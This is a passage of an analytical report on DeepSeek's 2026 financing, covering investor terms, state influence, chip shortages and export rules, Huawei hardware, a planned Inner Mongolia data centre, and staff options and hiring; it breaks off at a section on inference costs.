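*DeepSeek Financing Story*, which Liu Jing based on conversations with unnamed people in the industry, reports that DeepSeek had a list of acceptable funds. It first asked each investor for at least 5 billion yuan, all of it raised in yuan, and forbade them to resell portions to others. Very few Chinese funds can put even 3 billion into a single deal, so DeepSeek lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion and let firms combine several funds.

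Overseas money seems to have been the main obstacle. Liu Jing heard that one prominent investor had lost its place in the round after selling portions of its allocation to backers in the Middle East. The prominent venture firm Sequoia China also stayed out, and people close to it mostly blamed its foreign backers. These accounts are hearsay, but they are consistent with US and Chinese policy. The United States has banned its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and by May 2026 China was also restricting American investment, as Fortune reported.

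The rule probably concerned who owned an investor more than where the investor was based. Jiuan Medical (Andon Health in English) invested through a Hong Kong subsidiary, according to its *Announcement on Abnormal Stock Trading Fluctuations* (2026). The rule evidently allowed a mainland company to invest this way.

The list of investors has about ten names, but Liu Jing traced roughly 100 institutions and individuals behind them. Much of IDG's contribution was insurance money, and government-owned funds from the cities of Xiamen and Ordos had invested through CATL's affiliate. Korrun's June filing shows that the largest backer of Monolith's vehicle at the time was a fund of funds from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. Chinese state bodies together therefore have a financial interest in DeepSeek larger than 0.28%, though most of that interest carries no vote.

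### Do the terms protect the research?

Sun argues that they do, and that the terms exist to keep Liang in charge because he wants to build artificial general intelligence and puts that ahead of profit. Investors with votes could demand products or look for another chief executive, and investors who were free to sell could threaten to leave. The June terms allow neither kind of investor. They also exclude any fund that needs its money back within five years, which avoids the problem Liang described in 2023, when venture funds wanted an early exit.

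In May, before the June round, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent, according to one of Jiang's sources. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that Liang also said the company would keep building open models. People who attended told Liu Jing of a remark to the effect that if artificial general intelligence one day makes up 20% of the economy, a company that wants 5% for itself will lose to one that wants 1%, which will lose to one that wants 0.1%.

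So many investors wanted to join the round that they accepted these terms without bargaining hard over voting rights. DeepSeek had mostly chosen them before the May meeting, and most had never met Liang in person. One told Liu Jing that they were keeping every document from the deal and hoped to frame them one day.

However, the terms protect Liang's freedom to decide, so they protect research only as long as he prefers it. If he decided next year to build shopping assistants, an investor who had joined to pursue artificial general intelligence would have no vote on the decision and no way out until 2031. His record makes this unlikely, but the contract does little to prevent it.

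Investors can also influence a company without voting, most simply by refusing it more money. Outsiders put in about 31 billion yuan, enough for a year and a half of the chip purchases DeepSeek reportedly plans, so it had to expect to return to the same investors before long. This gives them little power while they are competing to invest, but it would give them much more after a failed model or a fall in technology shares, which would also hurt High-Flyer.

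In February 2025, Tencent was among the first companies to offer DeepSeek's model in its own chatbot app, Yuanbao. Sun sees this as a reason for the two companies to work together, and describes Tencent as a patient shareholder that seldom interferes in the companies it backs. But Tencent also competes with DeepSeek by developing its own language models, called Hunyuan.

Tencent has limited power over DeepSeek as a customer. The weights are free, so Tencent can run the models on its own servers without paying, and DeepSeek would lose no revenue if it stopped. If Tencent removed the models from its app, DeepSeek would lose some users and attention. Tencent could also hire DeepSeek's researchers, though Liang's firmest condition for all investors was reportedly a ban on doing so.

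The information rights may matter more in Tencent's case because Tencent sells competing models. An ordinary fund would use DeepSeek's accounts to check on its investment, but a competitor could also learn what DeepSeek spends on chips and how far it could afford to cut its prices. It is not known how detailed the reports are, and Liang could presumably keep them brief. Still, DeepSeek had published no accounts before, and it now gives Tencent financial information.

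CATL is in a different position because it does not make language models. Sun links the investment to CATL's business in energy storage for data centres, and DeepSeek was already hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That makes CATL a likely supplier. It would gain if DeepSeek built more, so its interests mostly align with Liang's plans.

The Chinese state had power over DeepSeek long before its AI fund bought shares, and no term of the June round limits that power. The state decides which chatbots may serve the public, which foreign investors may put money into AI companies, and whether a company may list in Shanghai. Liang took part in a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025 and has rarely appeared in public since, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site. If the government wanted DeepSeek to hold back a model or use a particular make of chip,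 it could act as a regulator without relying on its rights as a shareholder.

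## Compute: the chips DeepSeek lacks and what money can buy

In April 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that the preview changed his mind about outside money. He concluded that matching such models would take far more data and compute, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026), which summarises the report.

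Breaking into software is a long technical task with a clear test of success. A model has to read a large program, work out how its parts interact, and write an attack that runs. The same skills are useful in most programming and research, so Mythos would have worried even a competitor with no interest in hacking.

Mythos is probably only part of the explanation. In the same month, DeepSeek advertised its first jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to 香港中通社's *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026). The jobs were for a manager to oversee the delivery of a data centre and an engineer to keep it running. Planning such a site usually takes more than a few weeks, so DeepSeek had probably decided to expand before it saw Mythos, though the preview may have made the plan larger or more urgent.

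Mythos is a good reason to raise outside money only if stronger models need more compute, DeepSeek's rivals had been pulling ahead in compute, Liang could not pay for enough of it alone, and investors' money can buy it.

### Do stronger models need more compute?

In the May 20 transcript, as edited in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek believes in "scaling", which means building larger models and training them on more data with more chips. He said DeepSeek decides how large a model to train based on the chips it has, and does not claim that the result is large enough. Some people in Silicon Valley think scaling has reached its limit. Liang replied that this might be true for Silicon Valley, but that Chinese developers had never had enough compute to get near the limit.

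DeepSeek's efficiency has let it follow the leaders at low cost, but is unlikely to put it ahead of them for long. R1 succeeded with far less hardware than its rivals' models needed. However, laboratories with more chips can use efficient methods too, and DeepSeek makes its own easy to copy by publishing them. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, a rival with twenty times as many chips can adopt it and put the saving into a larger model.

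Liang said in 2023 that research needs more compute than copying does. In May he attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent and applications, to compute. Koutian Wu, who annotated the transcript, thinks this is overstated because applications also depend on customers' data, workflows and trust. Wu is right about applications, but Liang's claim is more convincing for models.

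### How far behind is DeepSeek?

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had reached its position with a twentieth of America's compute. It is unclear from the transcript whether he meant the compute of one leading American laboratory or of all of them together. The first reading is more plausible, but DeepSeek has never published a count of its chips, so outsiders cannot check either one.

The best outside estimate dates from early 2025, when SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* put the company's access at about 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips and 10,000 H100s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which matters when thousands of them train one model. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the machines,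 some of which were used to trade shares.

The transcript is even less precise about the lag behind the United States, which a single passage puts at six to twelve months, twelve months, twelve to eighteen months, and finally two years. Several people may have been speaking, or Liang may have been referring to different abilities. He was clearer about his target, which was to raise DeepSeek's compute from a twentieth of the American level to a larger fraction and cut the lag to six months or even three.

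These figures describe the gap at one moment, but fundraising gives a better idea of whether it was growing. When DeepSeek closed its $7.4 billion round in June, Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and OpenAI $122 billion, according to Semafor. Those amounts are about nine times and more than sixteen times what DeepSeek raised. Both companies also had more compute to begin with, so DeepSeek was likely to fall further behind if it did nothing.

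Semafor, citing Reuters, attributed the difference largely to geopolitics, which confined DeepSeek to Chinese investors and limited its access to American hardware. One analyst thought this made it pointless for DeepSeek to try to match American computing budgets. That is a good argument against trying to catch up completely, but Liang's stated aim was more modest. A lab that grows from a twentieth of its rival's compute to a fifth can run four times as many experiments.

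### What Liang could pay for alone

The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Liang's fortune at about $16.7 billion before the financing and $36 billion after it, according to *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026). DeepSeek hoped to spend 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) on chips in 2026. On paper, Liang's fortune before the financing could have covered that amount every year for more than five years.

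In practice, Liang would have had to raise the cash by drawing down High-Flyer or selling shares in DeepSeek, and selling shares would have brought in outsiders anyway. The increase to $36 billion gave him nothing to spend, because it came mostly from the price that investors paid for a small part of DeepSeek.

Liang could not have paid for a large data centre alone, even if he could have spent his whole fortune. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, once estimated that a one-gigawatt site filled with the most advanced chips could cost up to $50 billion, 香港中通社 reports. That is three times Liang's fortune before the round. Chinese sites usually cost less to build, and cheaper chips would lower the figure further, but probably not to what Liang could have paid alone.

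### What 20 billion yuan buys

Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted as many chips as it could get at a reasonable price, but that they were hard to find. He said its procurement department would have done "an awesome job" if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan on them that year. This means that DeepSeek might have trouble spending the money it was asking investors for, which is consistent with Liang's remark in 2024 that chip bans were the real obstacle.

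The chip in greatest demand is Nvidia's B300, which dealers sell in servers of eight. Nvidia is not allowed to sell it in China, so Chinese buyers rely on brokers who buy servers legally in other countries and reroute them to China. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters in April, linked a sharp price rise to a crackdown on this trade. US authorities had prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, and brokers had less to sell. Demand was also growing as more people used Chinese models.

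The supply then shrank further. In June, 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) reported new US Commerce Department guidance that a company registered outside China also needs a licence to buy advanced machines if its parent is in China. Prices kept rising through the autumn, as 钛媒体 reported in October and 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026) reported in December. The table shows how many B300 chips 20 billion yuan would buy at each price.

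| Date | Price of an eight-chip server in China | Chips for 20 billion yuan | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 40,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 22,900 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 8 million yuan | 20,000 | 快科技 |
| October 2026 | 19 million yuan | 8,400 | 钛媒体 |
| December 2026 | about 20 million yuan ($3 million) | 8,000 | 方 |

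When Liang spoke in May, 20 billion yuan would have bought more than 20,000 chips. By October it would have bought about 8,400 in China and about 42,000 in most other countries, because Chinese buyers were paying more than five times as much. If a Chinese buyer paid 19 million yuan for a server, roughly 15 million of that was due to scarcity and the other 4 million was the price of the machine elsewhere.

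At the October price, the whole second round of 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 chips. A year earlier, 20 billion yuan would have bought almost as many. According to 钛媒体, the price rise was one of two reasons DeepSeek made the second round twice as large as the first.

Scarcity also widens DeepSeek's funding disadvantage against American companies. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two rounds of 2026, and OpenAI's $122 billion is about five times that. At the April price of $550,000 per server in the United States, OpenAI's money would buy about 1.8 million B300s. At the October price in China, DeepSeek's would buy about 66,000, or one for every 27 of OpenAI's. Neither company would spend everything on one kind of chip, but DeepSeek gets much less for each dollar.

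Money can buy DeepSeek more compute, because a richer buyer can outbid other Chinese companies for the limited number of servers that smugglers bring in. Chinese companies as a group gain much less, because when several laboratories raise large sums in the same year and compete for those servers, much of the new money goes into higher prices.

This is a problem for The Next Web's argument that American pressure has backfired by driving record sums into Chinese AI. Chinese laboratories do have that money to spend, but the same amount now buys far fewer chips. In early December, resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that the B300 had sold out and that buyers who wanted a server at once would have to take an older H200, H100 or A100. Once a chip has sold out, buyers may not be able to get one even by offering more money.

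DeepSeek may find such chips more easily than its larger rivals do. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, reports that Liang told investors the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This fits Pan and colleagues' report, based on industry sources, that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. DeepSeek has less to lose from sanctions because it is a private company with little business in America. Its advantage could shrink when it lists its shares and has to publish accounts. Nvidia also refuses to service or support diverted machines, so a buyer goes without that help even after paying five times the normal price.

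The shortage has even raised the value of High-Flyer's old machines. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that servers with A100 chips, the kind High-Flyer bought for Firefly II in 2021, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Firefly II's 10,000 chips, in servers of eight, would sell for about 700 million yuan at the top price. The supercomputer cost 1 billion yuan new, and computer hardware normally loses most of its value in five years.

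DeepSeek reportedly spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of nearly 19 billion a year, which is some evidence that it could find things to buy. But infrastructure includes more than chips, and most of those months came before the steepest price rises.

### Renting chips, and the American rule of November 2026

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them. Pan and colleagues reported that in April a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent on a one-year contract. Three years of rent would have roughly equaled the purchase price at the time, so renting made sense for anyone who expected better chips or lower prices within three years.

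Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips legally and let a Chinese laboratory use them over the internet, at prices much closer to American ones. By early November, Nvidia had begun to limit this by requiring partners to keep 51% of their capacity for customers from outside China, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

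The US government went much further with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

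The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The B300 performs about 14,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, or 56,000 units, so about 214 chips, or 27 servers, reach the threshold. That might be enough to serve a small model to customers, but DeepSeek would need thousands of chips to train a large one.

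The owner of several data centres cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them, because the rule counts linked sites as one. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This exemption does not help a laboratory that trains language models. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

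DeepSeek has not disclosed how much compute it rents abroad, so the direct effect on the company is unclear. The indirect effect appeared within weeks. Companies that could no longer rent overseas looked for chips at home, and B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, according to 方. In the United States, where supply was better, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. The outside investment makes it easier for DeepSeek to pay the higher Chinese rent.

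### The bet on Huawei

Export controls do not stop DeepSeek from buying Ascend AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it gave the big internet companies. Liang said four Huawei cards equal one Nvidia card, but did not specify which cards or which task. At that rate, the allocation would equal about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

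Liang was more enthusiastic about Huawei's "supernode", which joins many Ascend chips into one large machine. He said it could fully replace Nvidia's comparable systems, the GB200 and GB300, in both performance and price. This can be consistent with the four-to-one figure, since Huawei can make up for slower chips by using more of them. But Huawei has to manufacture the extra chips, and they take up space and use electricity.

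American export controls make the weaker Ascend chip a much better purchase. At October's price, one B300 in a Chinese server cost about 2.4 million yuan. If four Ascends match it, each is worth up to about 590,000 yuan to a Chinese buyer, ignoring electricity and the work of adapting software. At the B300's price in most other countries, an Ascend would be worth only about 120,000 yuan. Liang made the same point, saying that Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's if he could buy Nvidia's, but that the ban forced everyone to use Chinese ones.

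He expected this to solve the software problem as well. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, so a developer who switches to another make of chip has to rewrite and test a lot of code. Liang thought CUDA's advantage was disappearing, partly because AI can now write much of that code. He said DeepSeek already used its own tool, TileLang, in place of Nvidia's. As more companies use Ascend chips for real work, they find more faults, which Huawei can then fix. ChinaTalk reports that supporting a domestic supplier in this way was DeepSeek's main reason for buying from Huawei.

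The investors were less sure, and training on Chinese chips drew more questions at the meeting than any other subject, according to ChinaTalk. Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in a few can interrupt the whole run. Inference is easier to spread over separate groups of chips. The code that DeepSeek published on 1 December runs trained models on Ascend chips, so it is good evidence that the chips can handle inference but weak evidence that they can handle training. In May Liang predicted that DeepSeek would prove the doubters wrong within a year, which gives him until about May 2027.

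Liang was less optimistic about supply. He called Huawei's lack of production capacity the only real problem with Chinese chips, and thought it might last for "this year, next year, and the year after", or until the end of 2028. 方, citing Reuters, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent could therefore end up competing for Huawei's Ascend chips with DeepSeek, in which it has invested. DeepSeek can use its new money to order early and pay in advance, but these far larger internet companies can do the same.

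The bet also depends on American policy. President Trump has said that the United States might allow Nvidia to sell its Blackwell chips, which include the B300, to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is available. DeepSeek would then get better chips for its money. But fewer Chinese companies would have to use Huawei's chips, which could slow the improvement in Huawei's software that Liang was counting on.

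### The data centre in Inner Mongolia

The largest project the new money could pay for is the site in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. DeepSeek plans to add one gigawatt of computing capacity there, partly in its own data centre and partly in space leased from other companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). Ulanqab's average temperature of about 4°C reduces the cost of cooling. DeepSeek wants at least part of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028.

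When Bloomberg reported the plan in July, no Chinese company was operating an AI data centre nearly that large, though another laboratory, Zhipu, was building one of the same size with only Chinese chips. American companies were working on sites of three and five gigawatts. The Ulanqab site would therefore bring DeepSeek much closer to its American rivals, unless they grow just as fast.

Bloomberg's sources did not know in July which chips DeepSeek would use. In September TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. By Liang's rule that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip, these would match about 40,000 Nvidia chips. That happens to be close to the number of B300s that 20 billion yuan would buy at the price most other countries pay. The site's one gigawatt would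 provide more than six kilowatts for each Huawei chip, several times what a chip and its cooling are likely to need. The order would therefore leave much of the site empty and is probably only a first stage.

The two funding rounds raised about $23 billion, less than half of Huang's figure of $50 billion for a gigawatt of the most advanced chips. A site in China with Huawei's chips should cost much less, and DeepSeek can spread the payments over several years, so the money may be enough for a large part of the site. Getting the chips looks harder, because DeepSeek needs ten times its reported allocation from Huawei and wants the first of the new capacity running in years when Liang expected Huawei's chips to be in short supply.

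## Talent: why staff shares needed a price

DeepSeek's first plan to raise outside money, in April 2026, was for at least $300 million, about a tenth of the 20 billion yuan it hoped to spend on chips that year. According to two people with knowledge of the talks, cited in the Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*, the company had no urgent need for outside capital and was raising money mainly to reassure its researchers, some of whom had left for rivals whose valuations had soared.

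### How a funding round puts a price on options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. It pays off if the share is worth more than the exercise price. Options typically make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and sometimes most of it, according to the Financial Times. Anyone comparing two jobs therefore has to put a value on them.

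Employees of a listed company can look up its share price, and those of a private company that has sold shares to outsiders can use the price paid as a rough guide. DeepSeek had never sold any, so its options rested entirely on internal valuations, according to an industry insider cited in Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (2026). An employer has reason to set such a valuation high, and a rival's recruiter has reason to call it worthless. A price paid by outside investors is more believable because they lose money if they overpay.

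A researcher with options on 0.01% of DeepSeek would have a claim on shares worth $1 million at the $10 billion valuation discussed in April, and $5.2 million, or about 35 million yuan, at the June valuation of $52 billion. If the researcher earned the options over four years, as is common, the grant would be worth almost 9 million yuan a year at the June valuation, compared with 1.7 million at April's.

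This example ignores the exercise price and dilution. If the researcher had to pay the April value for the shares, the gain would be $4.2 million. DeepSeek issued new shares in June, which diluted every existing holding by 8.8% and would bring the gain down to about $3.7 million before tax. A colleague who joined in July, with an exercise price set at the June valuation, would have gained nothing yet. DeepSeek has not published the terms of its options, so outsiders can't tell which case is typical.

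Knowing the price lets DeepSeek's staff compare their options with a rival's offer, but they will have trouble turning those options into cash until the company lists its shares or buys some back.

### From $300 million to 50 billion yuan

The Information reported on 17 April that DeepSeek was seeking outside capital for the first time. Three days later, Liu Xiaojie's source said the aim was probably to price staff options and let employees cash them in. *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar explanation from investors. The target then grew rapidly. The May valuation in the table comes from Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*.

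| Date of report | Money sought | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | at least $300 million | at least $10 billion | The Information |
| 22 April | no new figure | more than $20 billion | The Information |
| Late April | low hundreds of millions of dollars | more than $20 billion | Financial Times |
| 8 May | up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) | $45–50 billion | The Information; Crossing River |
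| 15 June | more than 50 billion yuan, raised | more than $50 billion | The Information |

Liang's fallback options are the best evidence that the April plan was about pricing shares. According to the Financial Times, he was considering a share buyback or a formula that would value DeepSeek by its performance. Either would have given staff a price for their shares, but neither would have raised money for chips, and a buyback would have used money up.

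Some of the early reporting, however, suggests that DeepSeek wanted the money itself. The five sources for The Information's first report said DeepSeek wanted a bigger "war chest" for the costly competition to build leading models. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026) relayed that the money could go to computing and to higher pay for top talent. The $300 million planned in April would have covered seven to twelve months of DeepSeek's existing spending, which a person close to the company put at $300–500 million a year, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. But High-Flyer could probably have paid that much from its fees for 2025 alone.

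By May, the need to price staff shares could no longer explain how much DeepSeek was raising. The higher valuation accounts for some of the increase. About 3% of DeepSeek would have cost $300 million in April and about $1.6 billion in June. But outside investors put in about $4.5 billion, nearly three times the June figure. Liang's own 20 billion yuan is even harder to explain this way, because a founder's payment to his own company gives staff little evidence of what anyone else would pay for the shares.

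Strong investor demand may also have led DeepSeek to raise more. The Information reported on 22 April that the first talks had attracted immense interest and that the company was now seeking twice the valuation. That demand could explain some of the extra outside money, but not Liang's contribution. The chip plans explain both, and the report that Mythos alarmed Liang fits the May target much better than it fits a plan for $300 million.

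### The researchers who left

Several well-known researchers had left in the six months before the first report. 投资界, an outlet that covers Chinese venture capital, lists four of them.

| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | New employer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | V2 model | Xiaomi, as head of its AI model laboratory | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | First DeepSeek model | Tencent, in its Hunyuan team | End of 2025 |
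| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images as well as text | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, as chief scientist | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | R1 reasoning model | ByteDance, in its Seed laboratory | April 2026 |

Tech Buzz China reports that ByteDance gave Guo a package worth close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. That was exceptional, but Liu Xiaojie cites industry estimates that rivals were offering other DeepSeek researchers at least double their pay. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) relays a report that in late 2025 one large company offered to triple the salaries of core engineers at the leading model start-ups. The start-ups had to raise packages to around 10 million yuan a year to keep them.

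MiniMax and Zhipu, two rival Chinese developers of language models, listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026. Their employees could now see every day what their shares were worth and sell them once any lock-up had ended, which DeepSeek could not offer its staff. In late April the Financial Times put the value of MiniMax at $34 billion, Zhipu at $58 billion, and Moonshot, which was still private but had sold shares to investors, at $18 billion. One of its sources said DeepSeek paid competitively in cash but was at a disadvantage against these start-ups, as well as Tencent and Alibaba, because it lacked a clear valuation.

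A market price can also fall. By mid-June MiniMax was worth $17.7 billion, while Zhipu had risen to $95 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. Someone who had joined MiniMax for its shares in late April would have seen those shares lose about half their value in less than two months.

The listings probably gave DeepSeek's staff a point of comparison more than they directly caused departures. Luo and Wang left before January, and none of the four joined MiniMax or Zhipu. Three went to far larger companies that could have outbid DeepSeek in cash even if its options had had a price.

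Few researchers had left DeepSeek. Tech Buzz China counted 391 authors on 27 DeepSeek papers and found that 25 of them, or 6.4%, had left. That figure isn't comparable to a normal staff turnover rate, because it covers several years and includes more authors than DeepSeek had employees at the time. Two of the 15 people who appeared most often on the papers about its first three main models had left. Even so, losing a few people who knew how its models worked could hurt a laboratory this small, and the offers gave others a reason to follow. Liu Xiaojie's insider thought the plan to price the options had come "too late".

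### What Liang said about his team

In the May 20 transcript, Liang calls team stability DeepSeek's "only core interest". A month before the transcript leaked, Liu Jing reported a similar account from people who had attended the meeting. They remembered Liang saying that keeping the team together mattered more than money and resources, and that failing to do so was DeepSeek's biggest risk.

According to the transcript, Liang also said the financing had already greatly reduced this risk, though no second source confirms the remark. The round closed almost four weeks after the meeting, so DeepSeek could hardly have spent the money on higher pay by then. But large investors had agreed to pay a price that every employee could read about in the news. If Liang was right, it was this price that had reduced the risk.

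In the same transcript, a speaker who appears to be Liang says that talent is not the bottleneck and that pay is a small part of costs, which counts against the idea that DeepSeek raised money for its staff. The second claim is easy to believe. If DeepSeek had 300 employees and paid each of them 10 million yuan a year, the figure recruiters quote for core specialists, the total would be 3 billion yuan, or 15% of what the company wanted to spend on chips. The real total must be lower.

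The first claim is compatible with Liang's worry about stability, because DeepSeek can have enough talent and still fear losing it. If a laboratory is short of chips, another fifty researchers may add little because they would have to share the same machines. But losing the five who designed the last model could still delay the next one by months.

Tech Buzz China goes further and argues that the June round was mainly valuable for protecting the team, since DeepSeek already had the resources to keep training models. Those resources may have been enough for the laboratory as it was, but not for one with DeepSeek's plans for chips. Options cost DeepSeek little or no cash, so it needed a believable share price to keep its researchers, but very little of the 51 billion yuan. More chips may also help keep them, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

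### The ban on poaching

According to Liu Jing, Liang's most important condition for investors was that they not hire DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own companies. The condition applied to both large companies and venture funds. Liang reportedly told the May meeting that DeepSeek was willing to help other companies, even ones that build language models, as long as they left its staff alone. GMT8 Press' *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* relays a similar report that nobody has independently verified.

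The condition is a real restriction for Tencent, which had hired Wang only months earlier. Tencent also took on roughly 30 engineers from ByteDance's Seed team over the past year, according to ChinaTechNews. But it is the only one of the four employers in the table that joined the June round. ByteDance, which made the most expensive hire, and Alibaba, which had been in talks in April, did not invest, so both remain free to make offers.

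The part of the promise about start-ups may matter more for venture funds. In 2026 many senior engineers left China's large internet companies to found their own, often with investors already waiting. Qi Junyuan, a former ByteDance manager, raised hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI agent company from investors including IDG Capital and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China). IDG also invested in DeepSeek in June, so it would break its promise if it encouraged a DeepSeek researcher to leave and found a company. HongShan did not invest in that round and made no such promise.

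No one has published the clause, and it is unclear whether an investor may hire a DeepSeek employee who applies without being approached. It is also unclear what DeepSeek could do about a breach. The most likely penalty is exclusion from later rounds, which would have worried any investor who hoped to buy more shares in the autumn.

### Keeping the first staff and hiring new ones

投资界 reported in November that DeepSeek now has a stock option plan and has given substantial grants to important and long-serving employees. The company's public ownership records show no separate vehicle for staff shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much of DeepSeek its employees stand to own.

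Few researchers seem to have left since the first round. 投资界 found hardly any news of departures, and a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews on 1 December said core staff had rarely left, though one person recently did so to found a company. Putting a price on staff shares may have helped, but this doesn't prove it, because departures were already uncommon, the ban on poaching started at about the same time, and a planned listing also gives people a reason to wait. Some researchers are evidently still listening to offers, since recruiters cited by ChinaTechNews said a package below 20 million yuan a year was no longer competitive for a senior researcher.

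Employees who received options when DeepSeek was worth $10 billion or less have already made a large gain on paper, but new hires will probably receive options priced at a much higher valuation, which pay off only if DeepSeek keeps growing. To attract them, the company therefore has to rely more on cash, larger grants and the work itself.

In the May 20 transcript, Liang says the team has about 170 people and that he wants to double it. On June 25, ten days after the round closed, DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the size of every department and advertised 33 kinds of job. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that the company said it had "never sought geniuses" and promised to give newcomers its most important tasks. The openings ranged from engineers for supercomputing clusters to specialists who would prepare training data in medicine, law and less common languages.

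The starting headcount for this doubling is uncertain. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网科技 in June that it had never had more than 200 staff, over half of them working on algorithms. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) cites a Chinese report that the total had already passed 300 when V4 came out in April. The lower figures may leave out some departments. Doubling could therefore mean a total of anywhere from about 340 people to more than 600.

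In September DeepSeek sought about 150 more engineers with two to ten years of experience, and no researchers, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026). The advertisement came from Cui Tianyi, who leads the team building DeepSeek's "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks. Cui said that data, training jobs, users and requests were increasing sharply, and DeepSeek needed people to maintain and rewrite the systems behind them.

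*DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (白鲸实验室, 2026) reports, citing a single unnamed investor, that DeepSeek aimed to have 1,000 staff by the end of 2026. That would be about as many as Zhipu has and more than three times as many as Moonshot, which has stayed at around 300. DeepSeek had about 300 staff in September, so it would have to hire some 700 people in four months. The article also reports that DeepSeek is recruiting for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model with selected questions and answers. Liang had previously regarded this as work for the big companies.

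By late October, the expansion was well under way, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). 投资界 reported that DeepSeek merged the harness team with the teams for its website, app and developer platform into one product department that month, and urgently sought product managers and designers. A higher share price may keep the original researchers from leaving, but they will soon be a minority in a company that until recently did very little product work. Because the staff was small, each researcher had plenty of compute and direct access to Liang, and options cannot replace either if the company grows too large to provide them.

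## Inference costs: what DeepSeek earns and spends

DeepSeek's reported accounts for January to July 2026 give little support to some press reports that the cost of serving a growing number of users was another reason to raise outside money. Revenue from the paid API was almost six times the cost of serving its customers, free users cost a modest sum, and new compute was by far the largest expense.

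### What it costs to answer a request

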